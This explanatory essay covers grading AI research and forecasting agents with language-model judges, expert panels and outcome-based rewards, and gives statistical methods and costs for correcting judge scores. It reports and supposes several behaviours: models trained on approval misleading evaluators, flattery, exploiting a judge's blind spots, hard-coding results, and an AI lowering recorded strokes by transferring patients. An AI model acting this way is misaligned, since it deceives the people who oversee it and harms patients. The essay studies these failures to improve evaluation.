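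The judge was also Codex with GPT-5.5. It had a rubric for each task, the original figure, the agent's code and a full record of the agent's actions, and it could rerun the code. The rubric covered how well the new figure matched the original, whether the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment really tested that claim, how well the agent used its computing time and whether it acted honestly. During training, the researchers averaged three gradings of each attempt to reduce noise.

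The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the tasks from a separate test set. But Faraday had trained on this judge's scores, and an agent could have got the same result just by learning what the judge scores highly. The researchers therefore asked people who had PhDs or were working towards them to rank attempts by all three systems. These people ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected from random ranking.

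The researchers chose those 41 cases because the judge put Faraday far ahead. The result is good evidence that a large lead on the judge's scale usually reflects something experts value too. As the study says, it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on a typical task. The experts also compared Faraday with Claude and GPT-5.5 rather than with the same model before training, so their rankings don't directly measure how much training improved it.

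A second comparison was less favourable. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the rank correlation was 0.19 between the main judge and an expert and 0.30 between two experts. On this measure, that means the judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 65% for two experts and 50% for guessing. These cases were deliberately difficult, but a judge that is useful for training can still often disagree with experts.

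The researchers hid the rubrics from Faraday so that it couldn't tailor its work to them. Hiding them can't fully explain the better result, because the models trained by Mahmoud and colleagues never saw their rubrics during training either. A more likely reason is that Faraday's judge could inspect the work itself. For one task, the paper described a search for better coding agents. Faraday ran the search, while a rival system hard-coded an agent that the search was supposed to find. A judge that read only the final write-up might have missed the difference. No experiment has isolated the effect of access to the code. Expert rankings from several stages of training would be a stronger test of whether the agent kept improving.

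### Training on people's approval

People have biases too, so a model trained on their approval can learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Developers usually collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against reward models and found that quality first rose and then fell as the model learned to exploit the reward, a pattern that later appeared with rubrics.

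Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to win approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer to a reading or programming task. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a careful expert panel.

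OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Experts would be harder to fool about facts in their own field, but a model could learn to exploit their habits. The lawyers in JudgmentBench seemed to favour longer answers, so a model trained on their choices would probably learn to write longer ones. Experts who check sources and rerun calculations are harder to exploit in this way, but they take longer to reach each verdict.

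### Training on outcomes

Confident writing can't improve a model's score when the score depends on a later outcome, such as whether a trial finds fewer strokes. Exaggerating probabilities doesn't help either, because honest ones get better Brier scores on average. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on resolved prediction-market questions. The model became about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, a leading model at the time, and was better calibrated.

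Training on past outcomes can still reward the wrong skill. If search results leak the answers, the model will learn to look for leaks. If the questions come from news reports, it may learn that the events they ask about usually happened. Both flaws also distort backtests, but in training they change how the model behaves afterwards.

A model can also appear to improve at forecasting when many training outcomes depend on the same event. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training questions depend on one election, like the policy questions in the earlier example. A model that learns which party won could improve its Brier score on those questions from 0.25 to 0.09, and its average over all 1,000 by 0.032, without getting any better at forecasting the next election. Testing the model on questions from a later period would show that its forecasting hadn't improved.

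A model that can take actions can also change the recorded outcome. Suppose a hospital rewards an AI system for reducing the number of strokes in the hospital's records. The system could recommend better treatment or the transfer of high-risk patients to another hospital. Both would lower the recorded number, but only better treatment would prevent strokes.

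## What ground truth costs and how to combine sources

Developers who can afford only a few hundred expert verdicts can use them to correct a language-model judge's scores. How much expert work this saves depends on how closely the judge's uncorrected scores match the experts' verdicts on the particular model being graded.

### What a verdict costs

Replications take the longest. A project to replicate 100 psychology studies ran from 2012 to 2015, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance. SCORE took at least about five years, since Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 description of it and its main results came out in April 2026. Both projects tested many claims, so a single replication can take much less time.

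In the table, a dash means that the cost is small or has no clear figure.

| Verdict | Money | Expert time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GDPval comparison by an expert | – | Over 1 hour | – |
| One PaperBench attempt, graded by an expert | – | Tens of hours | – |
| The same attempt, graded by o3-mini | $66 | – | – |
| One expert ranking of three or six Replica attempts | £150 plus bonuses | – | – |
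| Carrying out one research idea in the ideation–execution study | $2,660 plus computing | 103 hours | Up to 3 months |
| One review of the resulting paper | $50 | 52.5 minutes | – |
| One *Into the Unknown* paper, graded by GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 28 minutes |
| A place on ForecastBench's main leaderboard | – | – | 50 days |
| 100 psychology replications | – | – | 3 years |
| SCORE's replications | – | – | About 5 years or more |

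Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 comparisons for each model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person. The $2,660 for a research idea covers 103 hours at $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus. The 43 projects and 181 reviews would have cost Si and colleagues about $123,000 before computing costs. They also had to recruit 66 people to get 43 finished projects. The hourly rate was low for experienced researchers, but they could keep their projects and develop them into papers. A hospital would have to pay cardiologists much more.

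A language-model judge makes each verdict cheaper, but someone still has to write the rubric. Starace and colleagues needed several weeks per paper to write, review and approve theirs. With the rubric in place, o3-mini could grade an attempt for about $66 at March 2025 prices. The larger o1 would have cost $830 and was barely more accurate. Producing an attempt cost more than grading it with o3-mini, at about $400 for a 12-hour run by an o1 agent.

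Automated grading also takes much less time than producing the work. The nine agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their 135 papers, and the judge graded them all in 63 hours.

Expert panels are also hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on executive decisions, warns that an organisation loses access to its original experts over time. Adding a newer model then means repeating the whole study with other people, whose standards may differ.

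### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that usually agrees with experts can still give a misleading average score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 92% agreement could overrate one model by 8 percentage points and underrate another by 8. Without further information, only a gap of more than 16 points would guarantee that the judge had ranked the two models correctly.

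A judge can rank good models in reverse order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. They then disagree with the judge only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those correct answers as wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

Expert verdicts on a random subset of the work can correct the average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that makes no assumptions about the model supplying the cheap scores. For a judge and a panel of experts, it works like this:

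estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the subset

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 blood pressure reports and a language-model judge passes 60% of them. Cardiologists grade 400 of the reports, chosen at random, and pass 49%. The judge passes 61% of the same 400, which is 12 points more than the cardiologists. Subtracting 12 points from the judge's 60% gives an estimated pass rate of 48% for all 10,000 reports.

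The cardiologists passed 49% of the subset. The judge passed 61% of the subset but 60% of all the reports, which suggests that the subset was slightly better than the rest. Adjusting for this difference lowers the cardiologists' figure by one point, to 48%. The adjustment can work even if the judge is too generous, as long as it tends to give better reports higher marks.

The method corrects only the average, so the hospital still wouldn't know which of the other 9,600 reports the judge had misgraded. It also corrects that average towards the experts' grades, so if the cardiologists overrate long reports, the corrected score will have the same bias.

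### How many expert verdicts a judge saves

The saving is easiest to calculate if half of the items pass, the judge's two kinds of error are equally common and judge scores are unlimited. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The expert's verdict minus the judge's is then 0 when they agree and +1 or −1 when they don't. If they agree on a share a of the items and experts grade n of them, the variances are:

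- experts alone: 0.25 / n
- experts plus the judge's correction: (1 − a) / n

At 66% agreement, the second variance is 0.34 / n, so the corrected estimate is noisier than one based on the experts' verdicts alone. At 92% agreement, the second variance falls to 0.08 / n. The correction starts to help when agreement passes 75%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

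estimate = experts' average on the subset + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average on the subset)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In this example, the best weight equals the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts, ρ = 2a − 1, and the variance becomes 0.25 × (1 − ρ²) / n. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of expert verdicts needed for the same precision by a fraction ρ². The reduction is 10% at 66% agreement (ρ = 0.32) and 71% at 92% agreement (ρ = 0.84).

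To estimate a pass rate to within 5 percentage points (a 95% interval), a developer would need about this many expert verdicts:

| Method | Judge agrees 66% of the time | Judge agrees 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 384 | 384 |
| Plain correction | 522 | 123 |
| Best-weighted correction | 345 | 113 |

GDPval's judge agreed with experts about 66% of the time. If GDPval's comparisons fitted these assumptions, the best-weighted correction would save about 200 of the 1,980 comparisons per model. That saving is worthwhile because each comparison takes over an hour, but OpenAI would still need nearly 1,800.

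### A limit when the model is as good as the judge

The saving also depends on how good the graded model is. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with experts at least half the time but no more often than the model's work passes. No unbiased method that uses a random sample of expert verdicts can then reduce the number of verdicts needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge scores.

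The 71% saving in the earlier example is consistent with this, because the judge agreed with experts 92% of the time and only 50% of the work passed. Suppose the same judge grades a better model, whose work passes 95% of the time. It still errs on 8% of items, but only 5% of items should fail. Most of its "fail" verdicts are therefore wrong, and the saving drops to 31%.

Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and found that real savings were often well below the limit. With yes-or-no judge scores, the saving exceeded half only when leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

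The researchers also describe ways around this limit. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the best possible saving rises from half to three quarters. This could happen when checking work is much easier than doing it, such as when a judge only has to check whether the trials cited in a report exist. Developers can also sample separately from different kinds of work, such as short and long reports, but in the researchers' tests this rarely raised the saving above half for leading models.

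Another possibility is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for several models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s for imperfect tests:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad work it accepts) / (share of good work it accepts − share of bad work it accepts)

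If the judge accepts 90% of good reports, 30% of bad ones and 60% overall, the true share of good reports is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. To estimate that share to within 5 points, cardiologists would have to grade about 640 reports, half of them good and half bad, compared with 384 without a judge. But if the hospital could reuse the same error rates for ten models, cardiologists would need to grade only 64 reports per model.

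This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the expert verdicts are on work by the model being graded. The formula does require the judge's error rates to be the same for every model, but unlike several other corrections, it allows the share of good reports to vary. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a related method that allows the error rates to differ between groups of answers, since a judge may be more accurate on some kinds of work than others.

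### When the model adapts to the judge

Training a model on a judge's scores can change the judge's error rates, because the model learns to produce the kinds of bad work that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge from the last example supplies the reward for training. These invented figures show what could happen to the estimates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that cardiologists would pass | 50% | 55% |
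| Reports that the judge passes | 60% | 85% |
| Estimate using the expert–judge difference from before training | 50% | 75% |
| Estimate using the judge's error rates from before training | 50% | 92% |

The reports have improved by 5 points, but the first correction gives 25 points and the second gives 42. The second estimate is worse than the judge's uncorrected score because its formula still uses a 30% acceptance rate for bad reports, when the judge now accepts about 70% of them.

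Fresh expert verdicts on the trained model's reports would solve this. The average expert–judge difference would now be −30 points, so the estimate would be 85 − 30 = 55%, apart from sampling error. The method still works when a model has learned to exploit the judge, but the judge saves less expert work. In this example, the largest possible saving falls from 38% before training to 14% afterwards.

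The developer must also choose at random which reports the cardiologists grade. If they grade only the reports that the judge flagged as doubtful, they will miss the confident, well-written reports that exploit the judge most successfully. The developer can sample some kinds of report more heavily if it knows the sampling rates and adjusts for them.

The expert verdicts used to measure the judge's errors must stay out of training too. If a developer trains the judge on 400 expert verdicts until it matches every one, then measures its errors on the same 400, the average difference will be zero. The method will then make no correction, however inaccurate the judge is on other reports. A developer who wants to use expert verdicts for training, or for choosing between training runs, needs a separate random sample for the final measurement.

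### Comparing measurable and hard-to-measure instructions

Researchers could combine these methods to test whether training makes a model better at following instructions that are easy to measure than those that aren't. They would start with several hundred tasks, each in two versions with the same question and sources but a different added instruction. One version might ask for a report that cites at least ten trials, and the other for a report that gives the most weight to the most reliable trials.

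A model may find one kind of instruction harder even if it tries equally hard at both, so the two pass rates aren't directly comparable. The researchers should instead compare how much each changes during training:

gap = change in pass rate on measurable instructions − change in pass rate on hard-to-measure instructions

If the first pass rate rises from 70% to 90% and the second from 50% to 55%, the gap is 15 points.

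A program can check the measurable instructions on every task. Experts would grade how well reports follow the other instructions, using a random sample of tasks, without knowing whether a report came from the model before or after training. Each expert should get equal numbers of both, so that differences in strictness cancel out. Si and colleagues' blinded study is a useful example for the expert grading, and they also registered their hypotheses in advance. The researchers should record the length of each report, since a large difference in length could bias the experts or show them which reports came from the model after training.

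A language-model judge that played no part in training would grade all the reports written for the hard-to-measure instructions. It should preferably come from a different company than the training judge. The researchers would use the experts' verdicts to correct its scores. They should also record the training judge's scores, because if those rose while the experts' verdicts did not improve, that would suggest reward hacking.

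A gap could also mean that hard-to-measure skills are harder to learn. To investigate this, the researchers could have the trained model write a third set of reports, with a prompt that explains what the experts will look for. If these reports do much better, the model had the skill but didn't use it without the explanation. If they don't, the model may lack the skill or the prompt may not have helped.

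### How many verdicts the comparison needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level. Assume that about half of the reports pass, that the verdicts are independent and that one expert grades each report. Assume also that the program checks so many reports that sampling error in the measurable half is negligible. The number of expert verdicts for each version of the model is then:

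n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² = 392

The two versions together need 784. The total changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Plan | Expert verdicts |
|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point gap with experts alone | 784 |
| The same, with a judge that agrees with experts 66% of the time | 704 |
| The same, with a judge that agrees with experts 92% of the time | 231 |
| Detect a 10-point gap, with experts also grading the measurable instructions | 3,136 |
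| Detect a 5-point gap with experts alone | 3,136 |

The rows with a judge use the best-weighted correction and assume unlimited judge scores. Planning for only 231 verdicts would be risky because the judge may agree with experts less often about the trained model than about the original one. The researchers could plan for 784 and stop earlier only under a rule they had set in advance. The reports with the explanatory prompt would add 392.

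A second expert should grade about 100 of the reports to show how often experts agree. That brings the basic plan to 884 verdicts. At the rate Si and colleagues paid for reviews, these would cost about $44,000 and take about 770 hours. The total would be higher if many tasks were about the same drug, because verdicts on similar reports wouldn't be independent. It could be lower if the experts graded both versions' reports on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty between tasks would then partly cancel.

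The last part of the design checks the experts' judgments. For about 100 of the tasks, the researchers could choose questions on which a clinical trial will report within six months, ask for a probability in each report, and score these forecasts once the results are known. If the difference between the two versions' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, 100 questions would reliably detect an average difference of about 0.04. The test would not reliably detect a small improvement, but it could reveal that the experts had come to prefer reports whose forecasts had become much worse.
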